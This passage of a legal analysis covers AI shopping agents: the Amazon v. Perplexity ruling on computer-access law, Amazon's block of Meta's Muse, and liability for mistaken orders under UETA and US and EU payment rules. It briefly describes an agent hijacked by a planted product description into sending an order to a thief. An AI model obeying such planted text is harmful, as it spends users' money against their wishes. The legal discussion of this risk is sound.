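Under this reasoning, two agents that do exactly the same thing for Alice can have different legal positions:

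| How the agent works | Which computer contacts the shop | Who accesses the shop under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's assistant on Alice's laptop | Alice's | Alice |
| An agent in a remote browser, such as ChatGPT agent | The provider's | Undecided, but the provider is at greater risk |
| A service like Power's, which logs in with her password | The company's | The company, as the court assumed in 2016 |

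The judges expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity could control the assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself accessed Amazon's servers. The law firm ZwillGen points out that they also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, they assessed only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far.

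Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid connecting their own servers directly to other companies' websites. Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), likewise considers agents on the user's device less likely to raise CFAA problems. This gives developers a legal reason to run agents locally, where sites find them hardest to recognize because they share the user's IP address, browser and cookie.

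The dependence on design may also explain why part of Amazon's case could survive. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon was now relying on contract law more than hacking law. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). When an employee opens Amazon's site to test or adjust Comet, a person is accessing the site and no customer is involved.

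By December 1, the judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The August decision rested on evidence about a browser running on the user's machine. If Perplexity's servers instead send the mobile assistant's requests to Amazon, the first step of the court's reasoning fails. Amazon has not yet proved that the assistant works this way. To survive a motion to dismiss, a claim only has to be legally sound if the alleged facts are true.

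### Arguments over the ruling

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, he added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". His analogy is the best short argument against the ruling. Perplexity's servers determine which clicks will achieve the goal Alice chose, so it seems odd for the company's responsibility to depend on whose machine passes those clicks on to Amazon.

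Wu agrees with the result but thinks the test won't last, because providers are moving agents from users' computers to their own servers. He proposes asking whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the provider would inherit the user's permission wherever the agent runs. The provider would lose that permission if it used the session for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product.

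This test fits the idea of delegation better, but it is harder to apply. The shop never sees Alice's instruction, so it cannot tell whether a request was part of her errand. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit, but that is a slow and expensive way to learn what an agent was told to do. The test is also hard to apply to a hijacked agent, because it is running a stranger's errand rather than the user's or the provider's.

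Law professor Eric Goldman raises a different difficulty in comments on a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG helped by relaying their requests through many IP addresses. If courts should treat the person using the software as the one who acts, perhaps Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers. Goldman expects courts to examine how much help each provider gives, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

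The ruling's defenders argue from the purpose of the CFAA. McCarthy, who had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor", thinks the appeal court replaced a bad precedent with a better one and welcomes its caution about criminalizing users. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned the court that journalists and researchers also study online platforms with automated tools that work through volunteers' accounts. If a platform could make such tools illegal just by objecting to them, it could stop investigations of itself.

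The defenders have the better argument about the CFAA. Prison is a harsh penalty for a dispute over shopping software, and Congress can write a clearer law. But the ruling is a poor guide to attribution more broadly, because it identifies the person whose computer made the request, who may not have known about it or wanted it.

### Terms of service and the Muse block

The judges noted that their ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating its customers' access through its terms of service. Kaba had written in October 2025 that these terms, Amazon's Conditions of Use, already required AI agents to identify themselves in the store.

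Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn's website was not access "without authorization". But the lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

However, a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's agreement, but when Alice's agent breaks a shop's terms, Alice is the customer who agreed to them. To bring a claim against the agent's provider, the shop might have to argue that the provider wrongly induced Alice to break the contract or interfered with the shop's servers. Wilson Sonsini notes that the court left such claims undecided.

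Amazon used its terms this way in September 2026, ten days after losing its bid for a rehearing. Meta had launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8. On September 20, people who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a message stating that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

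When it launched Muse, Meta had said that each user gets a virtual machine in the cloud, where a background program stores the user's credentials. By its account, the agent handles only placeholders, and another component, Sentinel, replaces them with the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. This resembles the custodian design, which keeps a password away from the model. But the password is still on a machine that Meta provides, so Amazon's complaint and Meta's statement that the agent cannot see passwords could both be true. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's description and no published evidence for Amazon's claim.

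Meta had also written that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon still distinguished Muse from ordinary customers and has not explained how. It could not have used robots.txt, the file that lists which pages named programs should avoid, because Muse has no published name to put in it. Programs can also ignore that file.

The CFAA might give Amazon a stronger case against Muse than against Comet, because Muse's browser runs in the cloud rather than on the shopper's machine. Amazon has blocked Muse but declined to comment on possible legal action, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). By contrast, Shopify, which provides online stores for many retailers, has confirmed that Muse will be able to complete purchases on its platform.

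Enforcing the terms puts the pressure on customers. Wu points out that Amazon may close the accounts of people who use agents against its rules, but found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had closed any Comet user's account. Losing an account with years of orders would be much worse than having a purchase interrupted, particularly for someone who didn't know that the terms mentioned agents.

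### Who pays for a mistaken order

If Alice's agent buys $400 of paper, who pays depends first on whether she has a contract with the shop. The access cases do not settle who pays.

Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. The shop can prove this in any way, including by showing that its security procedure was effective. A correct password is therefore evidence that Alice placed the order, but she can answer it with evidence that somebody else did.

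UETA also defines an *electronic agent*, which is software that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a valid contract even if nobody knew of its terms. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw software that could act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition.

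If Alice's agent misreads $40 as $400 and places an order, the law probably treats the order as hers. The idea that the assistant is the user's tool protected Perplexity in August, but here it works against the user. UETA's rule for mistakes fits this case poorly. It lets an individual cancel after making an error with the other side's automated system if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. Here, Alice's own software made the error, and most shops show a review page before the final button. Her best remedy is probably the shop's returns policy.

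An order is harder to classify when a planted product description has made the agent send it to a thief. Alice started the agent and gave it access, so the order looks like hers. But someone else chose the address, and she would have refused it. If a thief had copied her cookie and placed the same order, it would plainly not be her act, though the shop's log could be identical in both cases.

Payment law has a separate test for whether a transaction was authorized. Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if another person uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act has a similar definition for debit cards and bank transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of learning about it is usually liable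 for at most $50, but her liability can reach $500 or more if she waits longer.

The debit rules make an exception when a customer gives someone her card or access code. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them, even if the person takes more than she allowed. A bank could argue that Alice must bear the loss when her agent misreads an instruction, because she gave the agent's provider the means of access.

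Alice has a better argument in the hijacking case, since she gave the attacker nothing and received nothing. The bank could reply that no other person made the payment, because it came from her own tool. These definitions long predate AI agents, and either reading is possible. The bank or card issuer bears the burden of proof, so a record of what Alice approved and what the agent had read is useful to both sides. If she gets her money back, the card issuer may recover it from the shop.

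Alice could also try to recover her loss from the agent's provider, but its terms may prevent this. Kaba's letter says Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details and disclaimed responsibility for data security.

The European Union's 2015 payment directive goes further than US law in one respect that matters for attribution. If a customer denies authorizing a payment, a record that her card or login was used does not necessarily prove that she authorized it. For most online payments, the bank must also obtain her approval for the specific amount and payee. If Alice approved €40 to the shop, her agent could not use that approval to pay €400. It could still spend the €40 on paper delivered to a stranger, because the approval does not cover the delivery address.
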